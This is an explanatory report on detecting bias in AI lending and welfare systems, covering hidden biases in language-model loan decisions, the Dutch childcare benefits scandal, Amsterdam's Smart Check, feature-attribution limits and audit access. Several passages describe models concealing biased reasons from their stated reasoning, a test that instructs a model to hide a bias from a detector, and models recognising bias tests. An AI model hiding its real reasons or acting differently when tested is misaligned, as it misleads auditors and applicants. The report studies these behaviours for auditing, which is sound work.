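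Arcuschin and colleagues consider pure confounding unlikely because the patterns recur across thousands of inputs and several developers' models. This argument is only partly convincing, because the pairs given to every tested model came from the same rewriting model, and a flaw in them could skew all the results in the same way. The patterns' recurrence across three different tasks is stronger evidence against pure confounding.

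About a third of the 52 effects found across the three tasks have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which seems to contradict the strict significance test. The intervals are probably wider than necessary because the method used to compute them treats the two paired sets of letters as unrelated samples.

### A check with planted biases

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the method detects known biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to be biased. For each of 20 factors, they told the model to favour one side or the other, either secretly or openly, which made 80 cases. In the secret cases, they also told the model not to mention the factor and warned it that a detection system would analyse its response.

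The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%) and identified the direction of each correctly. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini mistook related terms in ordinary financial reasoning for citations of the factor. It filtered out all 40 openly stated biases, as intended.

The hidden instructions told the model always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other. A bias that strong should be much easier to detect than a shift of 2 or 3 points, so the 85% probably overstates how well the method finds natural biases. Every case had a planted bias, so the check couldn't measure the false-alarm rate.

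Repeating the whole loan test gives a better idea of how reliably it detects small effects. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B, the method found a gender effect every time, the English and tone effects four times, and an ethnicity effect twice. No two runs found effects in opposite directions.

### Newer models and real applications

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models. The applications differed only in the applicant's name, which signalled race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For lending, they could rule out a rating gap of 0.09 points on a five-point scale, the size an earlier study had found in requests for charity. They couldn't rule out a comparable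 gap when the models ranked applicants side by side.

This doesn't show that the newer models have lost the 2025 models' biases. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic credit files and didn't vary religion, tone or the quality of the English. They also switched off the models' reasoning where they could and asked only for numbers, so the models gave no reasons that could be checked for omissions.

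Language models can identify a bias test from the way applications are presented, which matters to any monitor that queries them. In one study, models shown the same application under four names side by side ranked all four equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models identified a fairness or bias test in 89% of their answers, but in only 2% when the applications also differed in quality. A monitor should therefore submit the versions of an application separately and make them look like real applications.

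In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used real applications but smaller and older models. They gave four open models two versions of each of 8,373 American mortgage applications that lenders had denied in 2023. One version described the actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority. The other described a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were identical in both.

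Three of the four models denied applications significantly more often in most comparisons when the neighbourhood was a minority area. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas of New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applications had a white neighbourhood. Instructions to avoid bias didn't consistently reduce the gaps. Arcuschin and colleagues found the opposite direction of bias for ethnicity, so a lender can't assume that a result for one model and one kind of cue will hold for other models or cues.

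Agarwal and colleagues also compared the reasons the models gave. The fourth model, Mistral 7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it denied both versions, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-area version in 12 of 15 comparisons. An applicant has to deal with each reason before reapplying, so a longer list can be a disadvantage even if the decision is the same.

### Language models that lenders use

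Banks are bringing language models and AI agents into lending, mostly to prepare or check applications. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes an agent that gathers missing documents and verifies data. *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the bank's agents cut the compliance review of some small-business loans from at least eight hours to under one. AI also scores business borrowers and drafts loan memos, often at banks that haven't updated their rules (PYMNTS, *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan*, 2026). Some guidance for banks on managing models excludes generative AI, so it may not fill this gap.

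The most detailed published test comes from Austria's Erste Bank. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) tested a prototype that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to check corporate loan applications against 36 lending rules. The prototype supports reviewers and doesn't decide loans. On 11 real applications, it correctly marked 11 of 13 known exceptions to bank policy and found others that staff had overlooked, but it also raised false alarms. Voboril didn't test whether irrelevant details changed the results.

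There seems to be no published paired test of a language model in live use at a lender. If the model drafts memos, such a test would have to compare the memos, for example by counting the risks each one lists. A hidden preference in the model could influence the banker through the memo's wording, even if the model recommends no decision.

### From many cases to one application

All these bias tests measure how a model behaves across many applications, but they don't establish whether a particular applicant lost a loan because of a hidden factor. For the ethnicity effect in Claude Sonnet 4, the published figures imply that the decision differed within roughly 150 of 1,490 pairs, favouring the minority version in about 120 and the other version in about 30. If the 30 were due to chance, about 30 of the 120 probably were too, which is a quarter of the differences in the expected direction.

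*Unverbalized Biases in LLMs*, an online demonstration based on the study, comes closer to checking a single application. It runs two nearly identical prompts many times and compares their approval rates. A live monitor could run the same comparison on an applicant's own letter.

Suppose our applicant wrote a casual letter, and the lender's language model refused her. The monitor submits her letter 100 times and a formal version 100 times. The model approves the casual letter 40 times and the formal one 62 times. The standard error of this 22-point gap is about 6.9 points, so the p-value is about 0.0014. If the monitor checks ten factors per applicant, the corrected significance threshold is 0.005, so the monitor raises an alarm.

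The reviewer has good evidence that the rewrite would have improved the applicant's chances, but she still has to read both letters to make sure that only the tone differs. She also can't conclude that the tone caused this refusal, because the model refused the formal letter 38 times as well. The repeats also showed that the model approves the same letter 40% of the time and refuses it 60% of the time. That inconsistency seems reason enough to investigate, whatever the effect of tone.

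Small effects are much harder to establish for one person. Reliably detecting a 3-point gap under the same limit would take about 7,400 answers per version. However, an average effect of 3 points across all applicants may come mostly from larger shifts among borderline cases, which take fewer repeats to detect.

Sending the same letter repeatedly is less useful if the lender has removed the randomness from its model, because the answer will then nearly always be the same. The monitor would need to reword each version in several ways to see whether the result depends on the factor being tested or on the exact words. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes that financial institutions similarly compare a model's usual spread of answers with the spread after changes in wording, and treat a material difference as a warning sign.

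The alarm rule also has to allow for the number of applicants. Even with the corrected limit, chance could produce false alarms for up to 50 of every 1,000 applicants. Repeating a suspicious comparison with fresh answers before raising an alarm would remove nearly all of these.

A monitor that compares several groups at once needs a different benchmark. Suppose it submits the letter under six names and measures the gap between the highest and lowest average scores. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap expected by chance is about 2.25 times as large, on average, with six groups as with two. The researchers discovered this after comparing a six-group gap with the difference between two runs in an earlier draft and mistaking the result for substantial disparity. The monitor should compare its gap with the same measure taken across six sets of answers to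 the same letter.

The cost of testing seems manageable for large loans. Arcuschin and colleagues paid about $3,500 for 2.3 million answers to rewritten applications, or roughly 0.15 cents each. At that price, checking ten factors with 100 answers per version would cost about $3 per applicant, though more expensive models would raise this considerably. A lender that handles millions of small loans might check only a random sample of decisions and any refusals that applicants dispute.

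## Dutch benefit-fraud scores and the people who reviewed them

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a system much simpler than a language model to choose which benefit claims staff should check. The Netherlands reimburses parents for part of their childcare costs, up to 96% if their income is low. It pays in advance and settles the amount later, so parents may have to pay money back. The administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and drove many into debt, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. The system discriminated by nationality, but much of the harm came from rules and human decisions outside it.

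### How the model scored a claim

The fullest official description of the model is a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Each month, before the administration's benefits office paid out, the model scored every new or changed claim for childcare or rent benefit from 0 to 1 for the risk of errors. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring claims by hand as they had time for, and the model never decided whether someone was entitled to a benefit.

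The office built the model from thousands of earlier claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect. For childcare, the indicators included income, benefit debts, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and the childcare provider. The better an indicator separated incorrect claims from correct ones, the more it could raise the score. The office regularly retrained the model on new examples, including claims the model had selected and some chosen at random. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a self-learning algorithm that could change without explicit programming. That is true in that nobody set the weights by hand, but each round of training produced a scorecard with a fixed number of points for each indicator, so the model probably stayed the same between updates.

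The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020) that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator. Not having it raised the risk score. On the May 2018 scorecard, the indicator's two values were nine points apart. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, so, contrary to some accounts of the scandal, the model did not penalise dual nationality.

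According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the office included this indicator because a criminal group had recently used people from Bulgaria to claim benefits fraudulently, and because staff had found more errors in claims from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes struggled with the application. The office dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped predict errors.

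### What reviewers knew and did

The reviewers didn't know a claim's score or why the model had selected the claim. So they couldn't defer to a high score, but they also couldn't check the feature that had raised it or notice that nationality had contributed. They checked the claim against the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong. New claimants sometimes waited months for their first payment. People who already received a benefit kept the old amount while they waited for a decision on an increase.

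The benefits office published a study of these reviews, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected almost 93,000 claims, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and reviewers had reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases. A reduced benefit doesn't prove that the claim was wrong, so this percentage doesn't establish the model's hit rate, though 60–70% would be excellent for fraud detection.

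The study looked at 600 of the selected childcare claims, sampled by outcome and so not representative of all the selected claims. The office had written to 448 of these parents for information, and 221 hadn't replied in full. It sent a reminder to only 71 of the 221 and reduced or stopped the others' benefits without one. The finance ministry also admits that the office sometimes cut benefits wrongly because it hadn't recorded documents properly. Since reviewed claims became training examples, a lost letter could end up as evidence that similar families submit incorrect claims.

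Reviewers don't seem to have treated the model's cases more harshly than others. In a comparison group of 600 childcare claims that the office had selected for their high benefits, 197 parents hadn't replied in full, and only 14 of them got a reminder. The study compared procedures and didn't judge whether individual decisions were right.

### Rules that turned small errors into large debts

The recovery rules determined what happened after a review. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own share of the costs was enough for the administration to reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future benefits. If parents it had labelled as fraudsters had to repay more than €3,000, it also assumed, without checking, that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them pay in instalments. Poorer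 parents often had to repay more because they had received larger benefits.

The administration also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their homes, and some marriages broke down. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented.

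Amnesty International doesn't attribute all of this harm to the model. The model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 are recognised victims of the scandal. By June 2021, 19,000 parents had already received compensation, so most victims must have come under suspicion in some other way. Staff also selected parents by other methods, such as the check on high benefits and investigations of whole childcare providers.

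Staff also used nationality independently of the model. In 2014, after a tip about false tax deductions involving 120 to 150 people, they retrieved data on all 6,047 childcare-benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality. They found no clear link between nationality and abuse.

### Was it racial profiling?

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality is relevant to entitlement because foreign parents must be living in the country legally, but the indicator also raised the scores of those who were. The authority said the office could have checked for legal residence instead, for example by treating EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality and other foreigners with valid permits the same as Dutch nationals.

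Amnesty International calls the use of nationality racial profiling. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found too little evidence that the office had intended to distinguish by race or ethnicity, or could have foreseen that it would. In November 2021 it fined the tax administration for using nationality data, in the model and elsewhere. The fine was €2.75 million, according to the tax publisher Nextens.

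Removing nationality wouldn't have been enough to make the model fair. In 2022 an official analysis found that another indicator, "leeftijd-BSN" (literally "age–citizen service number"), also had a discriminatory effect. The name suggests that it measured how old people were when they received their number, which would have singled out immigrants without using their nationality. A second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that the office hadn't corrected the model statistically for bias. It also criticised the office for confusing the risk of an error, which the model was supposed to predict, with the risk of fraud.

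### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

The city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a system to screen welfare applications, in 2019. Guo and Geiger (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, an MIT Technology Review article reported with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporting team several versions of the model, along with data on how it had assessed real applicants.

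Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit applications. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to understand, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It also assessed the system's effects on human rights and consulted data protection bodies and the consultancy Deloitte. A council that included benefit recipients opposed the project, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

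The city measured bias by checking which groups the model wrongly flagged more often. It also tested its caseworkers the same way, which institutions rarely do before introducing such a system.

| Who or what flagged applicants | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Model after correction | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals |
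| Corrected model in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals and women |
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training examples so that errors by applicants with non-Western nationalities counted for less and errors by those with Western nationalities for more. The gap disappeared in tests, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

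Neither result held up in the pilot, which started in the spring of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications that caseworkers also reviewed. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did, was no better at finding the cases that needed investigation, and was now biased in the opposite direction. Guo and Geiger also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city hadn't checked.

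Chance could explain some of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 13% of the women and 10% of the men. The 3-point gap would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it would fall just short of statistical significance. The project manager wanted about a year of further testing, but the responsible city official stopped the pilot in November 2023, saying such bias would have been very difficult to justify.

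The decision is easy to defend, because the model had no advantage in accuracy to offset its bias. But it returned the work to caseworkers with a similar bias, which the city hasn't systematically corrected. In May 2026 a state commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in general, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

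### Would a monitor have caught the childcare model?

The official inquiries didn't try out black-box monitors on the childcare model, so the answers here are analysis and not findings of theirs.

A querying monitor that changed only an applicant's nationality would almost certainly have detected the score's dependence on it while the indicator was in use. But the monitor would have needed access to the scores, and the effect would have been small for most people. Suppose that not being Dutch multiplied the odds of an error by 1.5. A score of 0.05 would rise to 0.07, and a score of 0.75 to 0.82. A monitor that tolerated differences of up to 0.05 would raise an alarm only for the second claim.

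The benefits office would have learned nothing new from an alarm, since its own staff had chosen the indicator, but an alarm would have been much more useful to a regulator. In July 2017 the tax administration told the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it didn't use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The regulator could have quickly disproved this with access to the model. The head of the benefits office did not admit until April 2019 that the administration's answers had been incorrect or incomplete.

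The same test would have missed any effect of "leeftijd-BSN", because changing only the nationality doesn't change that indicator. It would also have found nothing in Amsterdam's first model, which didn't use nationality but still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often.

Comparing claims with similar past ones would probably have worked less well. The model used several dozen indicators, so many families would have had no close match in the record. Where a Dutch and a non-Dutch family did match closely, a reviewer could not easily have told whether nationality or some other small difference explained the gap in their scores. Comparing only who was selected would have been worse, because the cut-off depended on how many reviewers were available that month. The office could select a family in March and pass over an identical one in April. The monitor would also have needed a complete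 record of scores and model versions, but the office has no documentation of the model's training before March 2016.

Tracking selection rates by group would have been the best way to discover the problem. When the office examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores in late 2019, it found that people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented. It had the data to run the same check in the model's first year. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledges that the office's evaluations instead looked at technical performance, case handling and the money recovered, and paid too little attention to whom the model selected.

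A gap in selection rates wouldn't have proved that the model used nationality, since low-income families receive the largest benefits and may differ in other ways. A follow-up test could have changed only nationality to see whether the scores changed. Comparing error rates could have given false reassurance. If reviewers cut a family's benefit because of a lost document, the model's high score would be recorded as correct.

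### What no monitor could have repaired

Removing nationality from the model would have changed which families the office reviewed, but not how many, because the number of reviews depended on staff time. The newly selected families would have faced the same rules about missing signatures and the same €3,000 threshold. A monitor of the model would also have had no data on parents whom staff selected by other means, including the search for Ghanaian applicants.

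An alarm would also have been useful only if someone was willing to act on it. In Amsterdam, an official had the authority to stop the pilot and did so within months. In 2013, the deputy ombudsman questioned the national benefits office's nationality indicator and, after hearing the office's explanation, warned that the rules could still discriminate in practice. The office kept the indicator in the childcare model for another five years.

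## Whether outputs can show why a decision was made

A reviewer who receives an alarm about a credit score bought from a vendor doesn't know what the system takes into account, unlike the Dutch benefits office, which had chosen its model's indicators. To work out why the lender refused the loan, she has the applicant's file, the score of 54 and any pairs or rates the monitor has supplied.

Someone who asks why a file scored 54 may be asking one of three questions. The first is which changes to the facts in the file would have changed the outcome (*counterfactual dependence*). The second is what the system computed to reach that score (*internal mechanism*). The third is whether the score should depend on those facts at all (*justification*).

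Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. When the monitor resubmits our applicant's file with one more year in the job, the score rises to 71, so the score depends on time in the job. The reviewer still can't tell from this whether someone wrote a rule about the third year or the system learned the jump from past loans. She also can't tell whether the jump is reasonable.

### Three loan models

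Suppose two models each read an applicant's income and postcode and return only a verdict. The income model approves everyone who earns at least €40,000. The postcode model ignores income and approves everyone who lives in the north of the city. Every past applicant from the north earned more than €40,000, and every past applicant from the south earned less. The two models therefore give the same verdict on every past applicant, so a passive monitor can't tell which one the lender is using.

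A querying monitor can find out with one synthetic applicant, who lives in the south and earns €60,000:

| Model | Past applicants from the north | Past applicants from the south | Synthetic applicant from the south earning €60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income model | Approves | Refuses | Approves |
| Postcode model | Approves | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ethnicity-inferring model | Approves | Refuses | Approves |

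One query is enough only because the monitor had just two candidate models. An approval rules out the postcode model, but it would also fit a model that requires €40,000 in the north and €55,000 in the south. Each further query rules out more possibilities.

The ethnicity-inferring model estimates each applicant's ethnicity from their name and postcode and adds points for one group. It then subtracts the same points and compares the applicant's income with €40,000. Its decision is the same as the income model's for every possible input, so no number of queries can distinguish the two. Anyone who could read the code would see the estimate.

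This difference may matter even though no applicant is worse off with the ethnicity-inferring model. If an update removed the subtraction, the lender would start discriminating by ethnicity, and the lender might have no legitimate reason to estimate its customers' ethnicity at all. In practice, a model that used its estimate only for a few unusual files would also look just like the income model until the monitor happened to try one of those files.

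### How LIME and SHAP weigh a feature

A reviewer of a file with forty entries would like a list of how much each one counted toward the decision. LIME and SHAP, two of the tools the fraud analysts tried, can produce such a list using only queries to the model.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. It submits many random variations of the applicant's file and looks for the weighted sum of the entries that best reproduces the resulting scores. Entries with large weights count as important. A second run uses different variations and can give different weights, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in the weights.

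The weights also depend on how much the variations differ from the original file. Our applicant has been in her job for two years, and the score jumps at some point between two and a half and three years in the job. If LIME varies her time in the job by at most half a year, no variation reaches the jump, and LIME gives that factor a weight of about zero, but the weight is large if LIME varies it by up to two years.

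SHAP compares the applicant with other people, usually those in the training data, who form the *baseline*. It replaces the entries in a baseline person's file with the applicant's, one at a time, and records how the score changes. Because the order of the replacements can matter, it averages these changes over all possible orders.

Suppose the baseline is one person who earns €10,000 more than our applicant, has been in the job two years longer and scores 78. Replacing the baseline income with the applicant's lowers the score to 72, and then replacing the time in the job lowers it to 54. In the other order, the score falls to 59 and then to 54. Income accounts for a loss of 6 points in the first order and 5 in the second, and time in the job for 18 and 19. The SHAP values are the averages, −5.5 for income and −18.5 for time in the job. They add up to −24, the applicant's score of 54 minus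 the baseline's 78.

So time in the job is by far the most important entry in the SHAP explanation, but it has no weight in the LIME explanation when the range is narrow. Neither result is wrong, because LIME describes how the score changes close to her file, while SHAP describes what separates her score from other people's.

A single weight for an attribute can also hide a model's dependence on it. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) used a language model's outputs to estimate the weight it gave each part of a candidate's profile. Gender and ethnicity had minimal weights, yet the model's scoring still varied with both. This could happen if a model gave men more credit for experience and women more credit for a degree. Gender would then make no difference on average but would change many individual candidates' scores.

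### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that weights like SHAP's can be useless for predicting the effect of a change to the file. The main theorem covers every method with two properties, completeness and linearity. *Completeness* means that the weights add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average baseline score. *Linearity* means that if a model adds up a separate contribution from each entry, each entry gets the weight it would have had on its own.

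A model that uses only time in the job shows the idea behind the proof. Completeness requires the weight of that one entry to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline average. Suppose two such models each give our applicant a score of 54 and have a baseline average of 60, so the weight is −6 in both. In one model, another year in the job would raise her score to 58, and in the other it would lower it to 50. The averages can still match because the models can differ in how they score people who have been in their jobs much longer. An applicant who learns only that her time in the job counted for −6 can't tell whether staying longer would help.

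Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two ways a model might respond near the applicant's file, provided the lender could be using any of a rich enough class of models. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough. Suppose a reviewer uses the weight to judge whether a model responds to small changes in an entry. *Sensitivity* is her chance of recognising a model that does respond, and *specificity* is her chance of recognising one that doesn't, each taken for the hardest model of its kind. The theorem states that

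specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 50% for both, and no rule that relies on the weight alone can improve on that trade-off.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about any particular lender's model. If the model is a plain weighted sum, the weights give the right answer. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which lacks these properties, but LIME can fail for other reasons.

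The experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained small neural networks on five standard tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and used the explanation weights to predict whether raising an entry would raise the output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all of their experiments. LIME sometimes did much better on these tables, but there was no way to know in advance when it would. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for very simple functions whose inputs are correlated, as income and postcode are in our example. It proposes giving weights to groups of entries rather than to individual ones.

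It is usually better to test a change directly. If the reviewer wants to know how another year in the job would affect the output, the monitor can submit the file with that change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries are needed to detect whether an output depends on an entry at all, assuming a known limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example, the effect to be detected is a 1% change in the output when an entry changes by up to 5%. By their formula, five random trial values are enough to detect this effect at least 92% of the time for a single entry, with no false alarms. For ten entries that may vary together, roughly 20,000 are needed.

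The weak point is the assumed limit on how sharply the output can change with the input, because outsiders don't know how sharply a lender's model responds. A verdict switches abruptly at the cut-off, and our applicant's score jumps within half a year. Without a limit, an entry could affect the output only within a range so narrow that no query ever falls inside it.

### How much access auditors need

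Researchers disagree about whether querying a system is enough for an audit. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that it isn't. Their best argument is that queries can prove that a fault exists, but not that there is none. The same limit applies to the search for unfair pairs.

Examining a model's internal states can provide a different kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If an auditor couldn't tell from the model's internal states whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot won't adapt its answers this way than any set of sample answers. An auditor could look for traces of ethnicity in a lender's model in the same way. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and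 that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem.

They also want auditors to have code, documentation and training data. This seems especially useful for lending, where anyone reading the code that prepares the files could spot the fault that entered zero years in the job for every self-employed applicant. They don't accept that trade secrecy rules out such access. Auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

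Cen and Alur consider queries the minimum for any audit because they give direct evidence about the model in use. They add that the same test works on many systems, and still works after a developer replaces the model with another that takes the same inputs. A regulator could therefore check a whole market without needing specialists in each lender's technology. But Cen and Alur overstate the case when they call the results guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, because a system can behave differently during testing.

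The paper's most original point is that the burden of proof could affect how much auditors learn as much as any list of access rights does. If the law presumes that a system complies until an auditor proves otherwise, a lender benefits from handing over as little evidence as possible, whereas a lender that has to prove compliance has a reason to give auditors whatever they need.

The two papers are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, since access can be both necessary and insufficient. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries aren't enough in every context. Citing Casper and colleagues, they concede that inside access can be more informative about how to correct a problem. They also accept that testing a general rule may not reveal whether the system made a mistake in a specific case.

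Cen and Alur still disagree with Casper and colleagues about how much access auditors should routinely get. Cen and Alur think that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, and that large-scale audits can't be tailored to every system. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny. They also focus on different kinds of audit. Cen and Alur's main case is New York's comparison of selection rates in hiring, while Casper and colleagues worry about rare failures that ordinary tests miss. An auditor can measure a gap in a lender's approval rates by querying its model, but would need to examine the model's internals to rule out any hidden use of ethnicity.

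*Access Denied* (2025) argues that disputes over audit methods arise largely because auditors have too little access. For example, two experts with only the lender's records could argue indefinitely about the income and postcode models, but one query would settle the dispute.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much different resources help an auditor. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and used another neural network as the auditor to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. When the auditor's network was reasonably large, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, whereas access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. This is to be expected, because the gap is defined by the classifiers' outputs.

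Access to a model's internals mattered more for other tasks. Verdicts alone were no better than guessing for detecting answers that a developer had falsified. In tests on four large language models, seeing a single internal layer improved lie detection more than a larger data set did. But detectors with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and only 0.67 on new kinds, where 0.5 is chance. A lender using this method to check a language model's stated reasons would face the same problem, because leaving a factor out of the reasons for a refusal is unlike the lies in the training data.

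### What researchers have found inside hiring and mortgage models

The best evidence for examining a model's internals comes from hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on real résumés under names that suggested different races and genders. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. Once the prompts included details about the employer or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

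All of this came from inputs and outputs. The earlier tests had missed the bias because their cases were too simple, so better queries were enough to find it. More recent audits also use outputs alone. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, including current ones, for racial bias, using 24,024 paired applications for each model. Only one model favoured White-sounding names, and that model also favoured men.

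Karvonen and Marks used inside access to remove the bias. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. They averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction that represents race. They did the same for gender. As the model read a résumé, they moved its internal state v along each direction u to the midpoint b between the two groups:

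new v = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the state lies along the direction. The edit gives every candidate the same value of v·u and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. In the four edited open-weight models, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit also helped explain a dependence that queries had found. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. Queries can show that the college made a difference, but not whether the models were responding to race or to the college's reputation or location. The edit, which the researchers had derived from texts that didn't involve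 these colleges, removed most of the gap. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college, but doesn't prove it, because the direction may also capture things that correlate with race.

The study covered only two races and two genders, and its prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters use. It also tested hiring, so the result may not apply to lending.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* reports something close to our ethnicity-inferring model in mortgage decisions. Gemma 3 12B judged 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. It approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. Inside the model, however, the difference between the two groups grew from layer to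 layer until the last, where it almost disappeared.

To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers amplified it and added it to the model's internal states. When they pushed 32 approved applications with White names towards the Black average in the middle layers, the model refused nearly all of them at the highest setting. Pushing refused applications with Black names towards the White average had much less effect. In Qwen 2.5, another open-weight model, decisions on applications with Black names were the easiest to reverse. In Llama 3.1, the intervention mostly made the output incoherent.

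The experiment proves that Gemma carries information about race that its later layers can use, but not that any applicant was denied a mortgage because of race. The highest setting multiplied the average difference by 40, so the experiment tested the model's response to a much stronger signal than a name ever produces. Differences between names of the same race had far less effect, which suggests that the effect is specific to race, but those differences were also smaller to begin with.

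Even with full access to the model, the researchers couldn't find out how it represents race. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's internal state into features that people can interpret, and none of the features they found corresponded to race.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) reports a similar pattern in hiring. Three small open models showed no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups, but an internal measure of candidates' expertise did differ between groups. Artificially changing that measure changed the decisions. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, the hiring rate fell from 95.3% to 41.2%. Yet the candidates this model rejected often scored higher on the measure than those it accepted, so it probably wasn't basing its ordinary decisions on what the researchers had labelled expertise. Internal measures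 can be misleading too, and researchers have to check them against outputs.

### Whether the dependence is justified

Knowing everything about a system still wouldn't settle whether its decisions are justified. The postcode model can be described in one sentence, and a reviewer can find what it depends on with a single query. To judge it, the reviewer would also need repayment records, to check whether people in the south default more often than people in the north with the same income. Even if they do, the lender may have good reason not to use postcodes, because postcodes can stand in for ethnicity. The Dutch benefits office had found more errors in claims from people without Dutch nationality, but the regulator still judged the use of nationality as an indicator discriminatory.

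For our applicant, too, the reviewer would need past borrowers' repayment records. If their default rate falls only gradually with time in the job, a jump of 17 points is hard to defend, and the reviewer can overturn the refusal without knowing how the system produced it. But someone has to correct the system to prevent the same problem for the next applicant, and that is much easier if they can see inside it.

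## How bank and hiring staff respond to AI recommendations

A reviewer who can overturn refusals may still let a wrong refusal stand or overturn a correct one. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals chose whom to lend to or hire, and most received advice from an AI that was either fair or discriminatory.

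None of them had a monitor, so the experiment shows how people oversee an AI without alarms.

### Twelve choices between two applicants

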